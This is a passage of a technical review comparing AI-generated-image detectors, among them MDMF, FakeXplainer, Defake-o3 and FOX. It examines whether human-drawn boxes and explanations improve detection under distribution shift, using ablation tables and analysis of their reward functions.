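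The comparison uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two sets of examples are. It needs a similarity function, here k(x, y) = exp(−d²/2γ²), where d is the distance between the two lists of scores and γ is a learned scale. Identical lists have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. For a single test picture, the squared MMD is

average similarity among the references + 1 − 2 × average similarity of the picture to the references

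If the references have an average similarity of 0.8 to one another, a picture whose average similarity to them is also 0.8 scores 0.8 + 1 − 1.6 = 0.2, and one whose average similarity is 0.3 scores 1.2. Only the last term changes between pictures, so MDMF in effect ranks pictures by how little they resemble the reference photographs. Training adjusts the patch scores to make the MMD between batches of real and generated pictures large relative to its random variation.

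Zhang and colleagues tested their two main ideas, patches and MMD, separately by training versions with and without each. They trained every version on ProGAN images, and the table shows each version's average AUC on images from nine other generators.

| Features | Ordinary classification loss | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 0.901 | 0.865 |
| Patches | 0.932 | 0.957 |

Patches helped with or without MMD, while MMD helped only when combined with patches. How much MMD adds to patches is uncertain, because 0.957 is the best of five runs with different random starting points, which averaged 0.950 and went as low as 0.946. A simpler method that classified each patch separately and counted the votes reached 0.944 at its best setting, so most of the benefit seems to come from using patches. MMD also had only one number per picture to compare in the whole-picture version, against 49 in the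 patch version.

MDMF has another advantage because its reference images come from ImageNet, as do the real test photographs. This gives it a sample of the unfamiliar real pictures, which an ordinary classifier lacks.

The patches did reduce reliance on one shortcut, the link between subject and label. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on real cats and generated dogs, then tested them on real dogs and generated cats. The whole-picture classifier's performance dropped sharply, while the patch version's stayed stable. Patches can therefore weaken such a link without human marks.

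MDMF was less reliable on a harder benchmark and on degraded images. When trained on Stable Diffusion 1.4, it had an average AUC of 0.778 over nine generators in the LDMFakeDetect benchmark, ranging from 0.629 on Playground to 0.899 on Würstchen. On the ImageNet test, heavy blurring cut its average AUC from 0.957 to 0.812, while JPEG compression at quality 50 cut it to 0.914.

MDMF's heatmaps are localised evidence in that they highlight particular patches, but those patches need not contain a flaw. A painting of a cat and a black-and-white photograph of a school bus were among the real ImageNet images that MDMF scored as most likely to be generated. The heatmaps highlighted the cat's face and the smooth top of the bus, which differed from ordinary colour photographs, but a person looking there would find no generator error.

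## The FakeXplain study: human boxes and captions compared with labels

FakeXplain tests human marks on a larger scale than X-AIGD did, and adds written descriptions. Ji and colleagues collected boxes and captions for 8,772 generated pictures (the FakeXplained dataset) and fine-tuned a multimodal language model on them to produce a detector, FakeXplainer. They conclude that localisation and human-aligned supervision offer "a more robust and verifiable signal than classification alone", though they test robustness much more thoroughly than verifiability.

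### What the annotators marked

The synthetic pictures came from 28 generators, ranging from BigGAN (2018) to FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024). The prompts named one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories or used a caption from MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. After Ji and colleagues removed low-quality pictures, 23 annotators with some photography experience drew a box around every region that revealed a picture as synthetic and wrote a short description of what was wrong with it. They marked 5.42 regions per picture on average. They could also attach any of six tags to the whole picture, for problems such as wrong texture or perspective. The real pictures, sampled from ImageNet and MS COCO, have no annotations.

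To check quality, the researchers compared their own boxes with the annotators' on 5% of the dataset. They discarded all of an annotator's earlier work if the average IoU was below 0.20. This is a loose standard, since two boxes of equal size pass if they share a third of their area. The final agreement was 0.42, so even trained people often disagreed about where a flaw was.

The dataset suits a detector that looks for visible flaws, since 80.5% of the pictures had the tag for a wrong structure or attribute in the main subject, such as an extra leg. About 12.2% had the tag for an artistic style, though the two tags can overlap. A detector can tell a painting from a photograph without finding any flaw.

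It is also unclear how much of the annotation is human. Ji and colleagues say trained experts did the work, but also disclose using multimodal language models "to generate or assist in generating annotations", without saying how many annotations this covers. Ji's next dataset, described in *Locate-Then-Examine* (2026), relies on two such models for its boxes and explanations. Neither paper tests whether human annotations train a better detector than machine-made ones.

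### Imitation, then rewards

The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL in two stages. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers token by token. Each answer lists the boxes with their descriptions, then the tags, then the verdict. The model learned this format but did not get better at placing the boxes, as its IoU with the human boxes was 0.044 before this stage and 0.043 after it. One likely reason is that this training penalises a wrong digit in a coordinate without regard to how far it moves the box.

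The second stage was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced to improve mathematical reasoning. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely. To decide what counts as better, an earlier method trains a second network to predict the expected reward. GRPO avoids this by generating several answers to the same prompt and comparing them with one another, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. The advantage of answer i is

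A_i = (R_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage.

Ji and colleagues generated four answers per picture and gave each one the reward

R = ω · min(1, 1.1 × IoU) + V + F

V is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. F is 1 if a program can read the answer's format and 0 otherwise. The factor of 1.1 gives full credit to boxes that nearly match the annotators'. The overlap weight ω rises steadily from 0.5 to 1 over this stage.

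Suppose a model gives four answers to a generated picture, all in a valid format. Three have the right verdict, with IoUs of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the fourth calls the picture real and gives no boxes. With ω = 1, the rewards are 2.44, 2.22, 2.11 and 1.00, and the advantages are 0.89, 0.50, 0.30 and −1.69. With ω = 0.5, the advantages are 0.76, 0.54, 0.42 and −1.72. The lower weight narrows the differences between the three correct answers, so training focuses on the verdict.

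The weight starts low because, in early experiments where the overlap reward counted fully from the beginning, the model learned to produce many small, fragmented boxes that scored a high IoU without capturing meaningful regions. Ji and colleagues therefore let the model learn the format and the verdict first. When all four answers have the same verdict and a valid format, dividing by the standard deviation cancels ω, so the schedule affects only pictures on which the answers differ in verdict or format validity.

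### The same model trained on labels

On new pictures from the 28 training generators, FakeXplainer was 98.2% accurate, with an IoU of 0.360, not far below the 0.42 between annotators and researchers. The detector wrongly flagged 1.5% of real photographs. After JPEG compression at quality 30, its accuracy was still 97.7%, while that of NPR, a label-only detector that looks for pixel patterns left by upsampling, fell from 91.4% to 78.1%.

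The researchers retrained the 32-billion-weight model without some parts of the annotations to find out what the annotations contributed. They tested each version on familiar generators and on three outside datasets: pictures from OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, manipulated faces from FaceForensics++, and the evaluation part of the MMFR dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Familiar generators | GPT-Image-1 | FaceForensics++ | MMFR |
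|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 73.4 | 42.1 | 51.9 | 59.3 |
| Labels only | 93.7 | 60.3 | 64.0 | 61.2 |
| All annotations, first stage only | 89.3 | 59.1 | 68.0 | 67.1 |
| Without boxes | 95.2 | 69.1 | 71.5 | 85.9 |
| Without descriptions | 94.2 | 76.0 | 79.6 | 70.8 |
| Without tags | 96.2 | 77.4 | 81.7 | 84.3 |
| All annotations, ω fixed at 1 | 93.7 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 79.4 |
| All annotations, ω fixed at 0.5 | 97.4 | 76.8 | 83.2 | 77.3 |
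| All annotations, ω rising | 98.2 | 80.1 | 86.4 | 87.4 |

On familiar generators, the full annotations added only 4.5 points over labels alone, and with ω fixed at 1 they added nothing. On the three outside datasets, they added 19.8, 22.4 and 26.2 points. This is by far the largest benefit of human marks in any of the controlled comparisons so far, and it appears under distribution shift, as the theory predicts. Neither the annotations nor the rewards were enough alone. On the outside datasets, the model that only imitated the annotations averaged 64.7% and the model trained through both stages with labels alone averaged 61.8%, compared with 84.6% for the full version.

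The comparison keeps the network and the pictures the same. *Interpretable and Reliable Detection of AI-Generated Images via Grounded Reasoning in MLLMs* (Ji, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, confirms that every reduced version went through both training stages, without the parts of the reward that no longer applied. Three other things could still explain some of the gap.

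Some of the benefit of boxes may come from giving GRPO a finer-grained reward, whatever the boxes contain. If all four answers to a picture have the right verdict and a valid format, training on labels gives them identical rewards, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that picture. With boxes, the rewards still differ and the model keeps learning. Rewarding overlap with randomly placed boxes would test this explanation, as random regions did in the X-AIGD experiment.

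Another is that the label-only version probably had nothing to write before its verdict. In the 2025 version, the "no-bbox" model trained on labels and tags for the whole picture, without boxes or descriptions. It was 76.5% accurate on GPT-Image-1 and 83.4% on FaceForensics++, compared with 45.6% and 68.0% for labels alone and 80.3% and 87.9% for the full annotations. Adding tags, which contain no location, thus produced most of the improvement. But a model with boxes and descriptions and no tags did about as well, at 79.7% and 83.1%. Either kind of annotation seems to have been enough for most of the improvement, which suggests that the model benefited mainly from having to describe the picture before judging it.

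The boxes look more important in the final paper. Removing them lowered the score by 11.0 points on GPT-Image-1 and 14.9 on FaceForensics++, although this time the model apparently kept its descriptions, since the researchers scored its text. On MMFR, removing the boxes lowered the score by only 1.5 points, while removing the descriptions lowered it by 16.6. The two versions of the study used different reward schedules, and neither reports repeated runs on the outside datasets. The label-only result on GPT-Image-1 differed by nearly 15 points between the two versions. The gap between labels and full annotations is probably real, but with that much variation, the separate contribution of the boxes is uncertain.

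The last possibility is that the training files contained a shortcut. Every generated picture reached the annotators at 512 by 512 pixels, and Ji and colleagues describe no step that gave the real photographs the same size, proportions or file format. A model trained only on labels could have used any such differences to reach 93.7% on familiar generators, then done worse on others where those differences were absent. A model that also had to find flaws could have learned something that worked better on unfamiliar generators. That would be a benefit of the annotations, but matching the files, as B-Free and Dual Data Alignment did, might provide much of it with less work. Deng and colleagues, who include two of the lead researchers on FakeXplain, gave all the pictures in their own training set one file format and matched the proportions, subjects and aesthetic quality of the two classes. Repeating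 the FakeXplain comparison on pictures like those would show how much the annotations add.

### Label-only rivals on five outside datasets

The label-only version of Qwen2.5-VL may also be unrepresentative of label-only detectors. Ji and colleagues retrained several published detectors on the FakeXplained pictures, using only labels, and tested them on the three outside datasets and two more, Chameleon and FakeClue. Besides NPR, they included AntifakePrompt, which adapts a vision-language model by learning a prompt for it, and DIRE, which measures how well a diffusion model can reconstruct a picture. SegFormer and ObjectFormer, in the last two rows of the table, were trained with the boxes as well. All figures are accuracies in per cent, except in the last column, which gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, from familiar generators to the mean of the five outside datasets.

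| Detector | Familiar generators | FakeClue | Chameleon | GPT-Image-1 | FaceForensics++ | MMFR | Mean of five | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FakeXplainer | 98.2 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 80.1 | 86.4 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 13.5 |
| NPR | 91.4 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 56.9 | 76.9 | 14.5 |
| AntifakePrompt | 88.7 | 84.9 | 80.3 | 59.7 | 74.6 | 78.6 | 75.6 | 13.1 |
| DIRE | 91.1 | 72.7 | 75.2 | 79.3 | 85.0 | 62.4 | 74.9 | 16.2 |
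| DMD | 92.8 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 73.5 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 67.4 | 25.4 |
| Community Forensics | 88.2 | 76.6 | 75.7 | 63.6 | 42.9 | 59.5 | 63.7 | 24.5 |
| SegFormer | 94.5 | 48.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 71.6 | 65.7 | 58.1 | 36.4 |
| ObjectFormer | 95.4 | 46.2 | 48.5 | 51.3 | 59.8 | 65.3 | 54.2 | 41.2 |

FakeXplainer had the highest accuracy on every dataset, but it lost 13.5 points under distribution shift, about as much as NPR and AntifakePrompt did. Its lead after the shift came mainly from its higher starting accuracy. This weakens the contrast Ji and colleagues draw between FakeXplainer and label-only models, which they say degrade substantially under shift.

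Its lead over the best label-only detector was 0.3 points on FakeClue, 0.8 on GPT-Image-1, 0.3 on FaceForensics++, 4.0 on Chameleon and 8.8 on MMFR. The best label-only detector varied by dataset, so choosing a single one in advance would have given worse results than these margins imply. NPR comes closest to a safe choice. It trailed by an average of two points on the first four datasets, but by 30.5 on MMFR.

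These results change how the label-only ablation should be interpreted. On the three datasets shared by the two tables, NPR averaged 74.0%, against 61.8% for the label-only version of Qwen2.5-VL, although both had learned from the same pictures and the same kind of label. A detector trained only on labels could still reach 79% on GPT-Image-1 or 86% on FaceForensics++. The annotations raised the large language model from well below the best specialised detectors to slightly above them.

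The five datasets are also not fully independent. According to a description on the platform AlphaNeural, FakeClue includes pictures from both Chameleon and FaceForensics++. A detector that does well on those two therefore has an advantage on FakeClue.

It is also unclear how often FakeXplainer raises false alarms on unfamiliar photographs, because Ji and colleagues give only overall accuracy for the outside datasets. That figure may be misleading, judging by the results for LEGION, the flaw-marking model that Xiao and colleagues also tested. LEGION's accuracy on the five datasets was between 17% and 40%, well below chance for a balanced set. When Deng and colleagues trained LEGION with its published code and data, it labelled more than 99% of both real and generated pictures as real. If it behaved the same way here, most of the pictures in these datasets must have been generated. A detector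 could then reach high accuracy by recognising the generated pictures, even if it raised many false alarms on the real ones.

### Boxes without a language model

The results for SegFormer and ObjectFormer are the clearest evidence that localisation alone does not make a detector robust. Both networks normally mark image regions pixel by pixel, and neither is a language model. The researchers therefore converted the human-drawn boxes into masks and trained each network to predict both the mask and whether the image was real or synthetic.

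On familiar generators, the two networks were more accurate than any of the label-only detectors, and their IoUs of 0.289 and 0.299 were not far behind FakeXplainer's 0.360. On unfamiliar pictures, their average accuracy fell to 58.1% and 54.2%, below every label-only detector in the table. Learning where annotators draw boxes on pictures from 28 generators did not help them on other pictures.

Learning to mark flaws also did not make the verdict more accurate in joint training on X-AIGD. FakeXplainer writes its boxes and descriptions before its verdict, which might explain why it held up better than SegFormer and ObjectFormer, but it also differs from them in size, pretraining and use of text. Ji and colleagues did not train those two networks on labels alone, so the boxes may have helped them a little or harmed them.

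### Size and pretraining

Qwen2.5-VL had learned from a very large collection of pictures and text before the researchers gave it any annotated flaws. It could already recognise a hand, relate it to the word "fingers", and locate objects with boxes. A small network trained on FakeXplained has to learn whichever of these abilities it needs from a few thousand pictures.

The 2025 version shows how much the starting model matters. Ji and colleagues used the same annotations to train models of several sizes from two families, and the table compares these models with NPR. The figures are again accuracies in per cent.

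| Detector | GPT-Image-1 | FaceForensics++ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion weights | 62.5 | 57.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 69.0 | 67.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 32 billion | 80.3 | 87.9 |
| InternVL 2.5, 8 billion | 38.5 | 39.1 |
| InternVL 2.5, 26 billion | 58.1 | 63.9 |
| NPR, labels only | 79.0 | 86.1 |

Only the largest Qwen model beat NPR. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had the same boxes, descriptions and tags but trailed NPR by 10 points on one dataset and 18 on the other. Size alone did not explain the results, since the 26-billion-parameter InternVL model did worse than the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The InternVL models often gave no boxes, and a program could not read 13.7% of their answers.

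The revised training in the final paper helped smaller models on familiar generators, with the 7-billion-parameter version rising from 82.3% to 95.8%. Four models from other families, including newer InternVL models, reached between 90.9% and 95.1%. The paper has no results for any of these models on unfamiliar pictures. For now, the advantage of evidence under distribution shift has been shown for only one model, which needs two A100 graphics processors and takes 7.8 seconds per picture.

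AntifakePrompt is the closest control for pretraining, because it also adapts a pretrained model of images and text but uses only labels. It matched FakeXplainer on FakeClue and scored 20 points lower on GPT-Image-1. The underlying models differ too much for this comparison to isolate the effect of the annotations.

### Whether the explanations can be checked

FakeXplainer's explanations are specific enough to check, such as "Rearview mirror not connected to vehicle" with a box around the mirror. But the training did little to discourage false explanations, because no part of the GRPO reward scores the descriptions. A correctly placed box gets the same reward whether its description is accurate or invented. Every word in an answer also gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the description along with the box.

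The overlap reward also penalises correct boxes that the annotator did not draw, because they lower the IoU. In a picture of a volcano, for example, FakeXplainer marked a break in the lava flow that the annotator had not marked. Deng and colleagues point out that human reference annotations can be incomplete and that rewarding matches with them does not explicitly penalise fabricated evidence. They consider overlap "useful but insufficient as a sole reward signal".

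Ji and colleagues assess the quality of the explanations mainly through a preference study. They showed independent evaluators two sets of boxes and captions for the same picture, without saying where either came from, and asked which set's captions better matched their regions and which set was better overall. They collected 1,525 votes, excluding neutral answers. Evaluators preferred the human annotations to FakeXplainer's in 52.9% of cases, which the researchers describe as near-parity. FakeXplainer's output received 86.7% of the votes against the model that had only imitated annotations, and 77.0% against the one with ω fixed at 1.

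The votes appear to cover all six pairings of these four sources. If they were evenly spread, about 254 compared human annotations with FakeXplainer's, and the 95% interval for the share of those votes favouring the human annotations runs from about 47% to 59%. This range is consistent with either no preference or a clear preference for the human annotations.

Parity is also a modest standard here, because the annotators agreed only loosely with the researchers. More importantly, the evaluators chose the better of two explanations, and one can win that vote even if both describe a flaw that is not in the picture. The result shows that people find FakeXplainer's evidence about as good as an annotator's, but it does not measure the share of hallucinated claims. Nor does it show that the explanations help anyone catch a wrong verdict, because the evaluators did not have to decide whether a picture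 was real.

The study has one suggestive result on whether the boxes influence FakeXplainer's verdict. Annotators tagged 5.8% of the generated pictures "other anomalies", typically because their flaws affected the whole picture or were hard to pin to one region. FakeXplainer was 94.1% accurate on these and 98.5% accurate on the rest. In a dataset of this size, that means about 30 misses on the tagged pictures, compared with eight at the 98.5% rate. Ji and colleagues take this as a sign that localised flaws are powerful cues for the model. But the tagged pictures may be harder for any detector. The label-only version's accuracy on them would show whether they are.

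## Comparisons on generators released in 2025 and 2026

FakeXplainer was trained on human-drawn boxes and on images from generators released no later than 2024. Most other detectors that give evidence are trained on explanations written by a multimodal language model, and several have been tested on generators from 2025 and 2026. The best are far more accurate on these images than older label-only detectors. But they also have larger networks, different training data and more reasoning steps, so it is hard to attribute their higher accuracy to the evidence unless researchers changed one factor at a time.

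### The main designs

FakeVLM is a multimodal language model fine-tuned on FakeClue, a set of 100,000 pictures with explanations written by several other models. It returns a verdict and a written explanation but doesn't mark where in the picture the evidence is. The explanation can be uninformative. In five of the six examples in Deng and colleagues' supplement, FakeVLM gave the same sentence about "underlying characteristic inconsistencies".

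LEGION, FakeShield and SIDA also mark regions. LEGION and FakeShield use an added segmentation module that outputs a mask of the suspicious pixels. LEGION's masks are meant to cover visible flaws, while FakeShield's and SIDA's cover whatever a model generated or altered, whether or not it looks flawed.

A third group of detectors looks at parts of the picture again. A small flaw can disappear when a multimodal language model converts a whole picture into a limited number of vectors. Cropping a region and feeding it in separately gives that region more vectors. The detector in *Locate-Then-Examine* does this once per picture, while Defake-o3 determines the number of crops itself.

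### How Defake-o3 learns what counts as evidence

Deng and colleagues trained Defake-o3 on GroundFake, a set of 8,000 photographs and 8,000 generated pictures. They matched the two classes in file format, proportions, subject and aesthetic score, and used FLUX.1-dev to generate 1,500 pictures with the faults of ordinary photographs, such as underexposure and motion blur. A detector trained on these pictures is less likely to treat a polished look as a sign that an image was generated.

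Gemini 3 Pro was given the correct label for each picture and described the picture region by region. For generated pictures, it also listed claims, each tied to a box in the image. Three annotators from a team of six then judged whether each claim matched its box and was specific to AI generation. The majority accepted 75.0% of the claims, and all three agreed on 89.4%. Each batch also contained claims about real photographs, some deliberately false, and the annotators had to redo any batch in which they accepted more than 5% of these.

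A quarter of the claims failed even though Gemini had been told that the pictures were generated. This is a reason to distrust training sets with unchecked machine-written explanations. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, rewrote the inspections so that they no longer relied on rejected claims.

The votes were also used to train a second model, the Evidence Verifier. It receives the picture, the box, the cropped region and the claim, and outputs a validity score between 0 and 1. Its target is the share of annotators who accepted the claim, so two votes out of three give a target of 0.67.

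Defake-o3 itself is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights. It first imitated the rewritten inspections, learning to request an enlarged region, examine it, and finally list its evidence and verdict. GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind FakeXplainer, came next. The reward for an answer in a valid format is

R = C + ½ (M + V)

C is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise. The second term applies only when the verdict is "generated". M measures agreement with the reference evidence by adding the IoU of the boxes to a score for shared wording. It is 0 for a real photograph. V comes from the verifier. A claim with a validity score s below 0.5 scores −1, and any other claim scores (s − 0.5)/0.5. Every penalty counts, but only the best claim receives its full score and the second best receives half, so a long list of weak claims brings no benefit.

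Suppose the model correctly labels a picture as generated and makes three claims with validity scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3. The claims are worth 0.8, 0.4 and −1, so V is 0.8 + 0.2 − 1 = 0. If M is 0.5, the reward is 1.25. Without the third claim, V would be 1 and, with M unchanged, the reward would be 1.75.

This reward also affects the verdict. If M is 0, a correct "generated" verdict receives 1 with no claims but −0.5 with three invalid claims, which is less than the 0 for wrongly labelling the picture real. On a real photograph, an incorrect "generated" verdict receives 0 with no claims and −0.5 with one invalid claim.

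### Results on FakeFrontier

To test the detector on newer pictures, Deng and colleagues built FakeFrontier from 2,000 photographs and 200 pictures from each of ten generators. Nearly all the generators date from 2025, including GPT-Image-1.5, Seedream 4.5 and FLUX.2-pro. The test is not entirely out of distribution, because one of the ten, Nano Banana, also supplied training pictures, and half the photographs come from the same collection as those in GroundFake.

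The Defake-CoT version in the table writes an inspection but cannot zoom. Defake-Direct gives its evidence and verdict without an inspection.

| Detector | Trained on GroundFake | GroundFake accuracy | FakeFrontier accuracy | Real pictures labelled real | Generated pictures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defake-o3 | Yes | 99.2% | 92.3% | 90.2% | 94.5% |
| Defake-CoT | Yes | 99.2% | 91.0% | 86.8% | 95.3% |
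| Defake-Direct | Yes | 95.8% | 81.6% | 84.9% | 78.3% |
| FakeVLM | No | 85.7% | 71.1% | 71.3% | 71.0% |
| CNNSpot | Yes | 97.6% | 65.0% | 82.0% | 47.9% |
| AIDE | Yes | 92.4% | 62.9% | 75.0% | 50.8% |
| FakeShield | No | 49.4% | 61.3% | 81.4% | 41.1% |
| LEGION | No | 50.2% | 50.0% | 99.3% | 0.5% |
| NPR | Yes | 83.8% | 48.9% | 86.1% | 11.5% |

Giving evidence did not by itself make a detector robust. LEGION did no better than chance, and FakeShield did worse than CNNSpot, a 2020 detector that outputs only a label. However, FakeVLM and FakeShield used their developers' weights and LEGION was trained on its own dataset, so these three also had different training images. The retrained CNNSpot, AIDE and NPR allow a fairer comparison.

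Defake-o3 led CNNSpot by 27.3 points on FakeFrontier but by only 1.6 on familiar data. Comparisons with the two other Defake versions attribute 16.6 points of the FakeFrontier gap to the change from CNNSpot to Defake-Direct, 9.5 to the written inspection, and 1.3 to zooming.

The first part mixes several causes, because Defake-Direct differs from CNNSpot in its network, pretraining and training on evidence. A version of Qwen3-VL trained on labels alone would separate these causes, but the main comparison doesn't include one. Pretraining probably matters a good deal, because Qwen3-VL was 82.4% accurate on GroundFake before any fine-tuning, nearly as accurate as NPR was after training on that dataset.

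The 9.5-point gain from the inspection is easier to interpret because all the Defake versions were trained on the same pictures and claims. Describing a picture region by region before giving a verdict evidently helped. Such a description is also a kind of evidence, but nobody has tested whether other reasoning of the same length would help as much.

Zooming cut false alarms from 13.3% to 9.8%, but the detector missed slightly more generated images and slowed from 8.2 to 2.6 images per second on eight A100 processors. The overall gain of 1.3 points may be due to chance. When the researchers raised the verifier's share of the evidence reward from 0 to 1 in equal steps, accuracy on GroundFake was 98.6%, 96.2%, 99.2%, 91.0% and 98.4%. The only obvious explanation for these swings is that training runs differ by several points.

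Another experiment isolates the effect of the human judgments. Before reinforcement learning, a model trained on all of Gemini's claims was 87.6% accurate on FakeFrontier. Removing the claims that annotators had rejected raised accuracy to 89.4%. False alarms fell from 16.4% to 11.7%, probably because a model that has learned to call normal hands malformed will also do so in photographs. Recall fell slightly, from 91.6% to 90.4%. The model was already 22.6 points ahead of CNNSpot without the human filter, so most of its lead had other causes. Reinforcement learning added another 2.9 points, but it rewarded correct verdicts as well as valid claims.

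Defake-o3 also had the highest accuracy on three outside datasets, after the researchers removed generators that it had seen in training.

| Detector | AIGI-Now | EvalGEN | MNW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defake-o3 | 91.8% | 98.7% | 88.7% |
| FakeVLM | 86.0% | 96.7% | 84.2% |
| AIDE | 84.7% | 70.5% | 77.1% |
| CNNSpot | 77.3% | 76.6% | 64.4% |
| LEGION | 50.0% | 9.1% | 2.7% |

LEGION's low scores suggest that EvalGEN and MNW contain few real pictures, so high accuracy on these sets mostly reflects high recall on synthetic ones. FakeVLM scored within six points of Defake-o3 on all three sets even though it gives stock explanations, which suggests that a detector can do well on unfamiliar pictures without giving specific evidence.

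### Looking twice at the same picture

The detector in *Locate-Then-Examine* runs the same model twice. In the first round, the model gives a provisional verdict, an explanation and a set of boxes. A program then crops the boxed regions, and the model gives its final verdict from the crops and the full image.

The training set, TRACE, has 10,000 photographs and 10,000 pictures from GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. GPT-4o was given each image's label and wrote an explanation for it, and Qwen2.5-VL used the explanations to draw boxes on the images. Unlike FakeXplained, TRACE also has boxes on real photographs, so the detector can mark regions that look authentic.

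An earlier version of the study, *Zoom-In to Sort AI-Generated Images Out* (Ji, Yan and colleagues, 2025), has the controls that Defake-o3 lacks. Ji, Yan and colleagues trained several versions of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and tested them on new images from the same two generators.

| Version | First verdict | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | 58.7% |
| One round, explanation | – | 86.9% |
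| One round, verdict only | – | 89.7% |
| One round, explanation and boxes | – | 91.4% |
| Two rounds | 87.3% | 97.2% |
| Two rounds, random crops | 87.3% | 84.2% |
| Two rounds, no reward for wording | 86.8% | 92.9% |
| Two rounds, both verdicts rewarded | 94.8% | 94.4% |

In a single round, explanations and boxes together added only 1.7 points to the verdict-only model. Explanations without boxes cost 2.8 points.

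The second round appears to help far more. It changed 10.9% of the verdicts, and 95.6% of those changes were correct. With random crops, it changed 19.6% of the verdicts, and only 42.1% of those changes were correct. The second round therefore helped only when the crops showed regions that the model had picked. The first verdicts were equally accurate in both tests, which suggests that both used the same trained model with different crops. Random crops may have done extra harm because the model had never trained on them.

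The rise from 87.3% to 97.2% exaggerates the benefit of the second look, because training rewarded the first answer for its boxes but not for its verdict. When Ji and colleagues rewarded both verdicts, the first reached 94.8% and the second look no longer improved on it. The full method scores 2.4 points higher than that first verdict, but takes 24.0 seconds per picture, compared with 10.9 for a single round.

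Rewarding the explanation for sharing words with GPT-4o's reference added 4.3 points. This could mean that better explanations lead to better verdicts. However, GPT-4o was given the labels, so its wording differs between real and generated pictures, and rewarding a match partly rewards the correct verdict a second time. Like FakeXplain's box reward, this reward may also help simply by giving GRPO a finer-grained signal.

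All these controls use familiar generators, so they cannot show whether evidence helps under distribution shift. The supplement to *Locate-Then-Examine* says that generalisation "has not yet been thoroughly evaluated". In its compression test, lowering the JPEG quality from 80 to 30 reduced the accuracy of the paper's detector from 97.0% to 96.4% and NPR's from 86.9% to 83.5%.

### FOX: explaining a verdict that is already fixed

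FOX takes the opposite approach and keeps explanations away from the verdict. *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* describes its training in three stages:

1. A DINOv3 network, the successor of the DINOv2 network in the X-AIGD experiment, and a small classifier learn from labels alone. The researchers stop training where AUC on Chameleon is highest, then fix all the weights.
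2. A separate network, the predictor, learns to convert the detector's internal features into a vector that represents an explanation.
3. A small version of Qwen2.5-VL learns to write the explanation from the picture, the word "real" or "fake", and four vectors from the predictor.

The second stage relies on a text encoder, a network that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. The predictor never has to reproduce the wording of the reference explanation, only to land closer to its vector than to those of other explanations. For one picture, the loss is

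L = −log [ exp(a/0.05) / Σ exp(a_m/0.05) ]

Here a is the similarity between the predicted vector and the picture's own explanation, and the sum runs over the predicted vector's similarities a_m to every explanation in the batch, including the picture's own. If the similarities are 0.9 for the right explanation and 0.8 and 0.7 for two others, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. A full batch has 2,048 explanations. The loss also includes the same comparison from explanations to pictures. The researchers compare similarities because even unrelated texts tend to have similar vectors, so a high value means little by itself.

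The explanations come from a dataset of edited photographs that Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues built with a series of models (*XPlainVerse*, 2026). One model proposed edits and others carried them out. Another model listed the visible differences from the original, and a text-only model discarded pictures that did not match the instruction. About 265,000 of 609,000 candidates remained. The model that wrote each explanation was given the edited picture, the original, the instruction and the list of differences, so it could describe a change that nobody could detect from the edited picture alone.

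Narang and colleagues also collected explanations from 12 people for 2,000 pictures. Raters preferred the detailed machine-written explanations in 61.8% of comparisons and the human ones in 30.0%. Human explanations also vary from person to person, so they are not a fixed standard. When five people described the same ten pictures, their agreement on the supporting evidence was 0.44 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 1.

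FOX had a mean AUC of 0.974 on 14 unseen generators, 3.7 points above the runner-up, DINO-MAC, a label-only detector retrained on the same data. FOX is in effect also a label-only detector, with a separate program that explains its output. The explanations cannot have contributed to its lead, because the detector had finished training before it was given any of them.

The researchers also tried training the detector and the explanations together.

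| Training | Mean AUC on 14 unseen generators |
|---|---|
| Detector first, explanations afterwards | 0.974 |
| Shared layers, stopped early for detection | 0.969 |
| Shared layers, trained longer for explanation | 0.945 |
| Detector, predictor and language model together | 0.934 |

Learning to explain never improved detection here and may have harmed it. The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, where the researchers chose the stopping point for detection. Those rows differ by only half a point, and each comes from a single training run. Part of the larger drop in the third row may come from stopping at the wrong time. In a separate test on five older generators, the same training run had a mean AUC of 0.950 when the researchers chose the stopping point on familiar data and 0.997 when they chose it on Chameleon. Models wrote the explanations, which had no boxes, so the experiment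 does not test human marks.

FOX seems to perform well mainly because of its pretrained network. With frozen weights and the same classifier design, DINOv3 had a mean AUC of 0.988 on those five generators, compared with 0.947 for DINOv2, 0.881 for CLIP and 0.691 for V-JEPA 2, which was pretrained on video. The choice of network made more difference than any evidence training in these studies.

GPT-Image-2, from 2026, was among the hardest generators to detect. FOX had an AUC of 0.907 on it, DeFake 0.826, SIDA 0.823, a retrained B-Free 0.789 and FakeVLM 0.366. DeFake and B-Free output only a label, so the detectors that also give evidence were not consistently ahead. FOX's lead was narrower in average precision, where it scored 0.853, SIDA 0.823, the retrained B-Free 0.747 and FakeVLM 0.423. But SIDA's average precision equals its AUC to three decimals on all four of the newest generators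 in the main comparison, which looks like a copying error. FOX did poorly on a small version of FLUX.2, with an AUC of 0.536 compared with 0.865 for DeFake.

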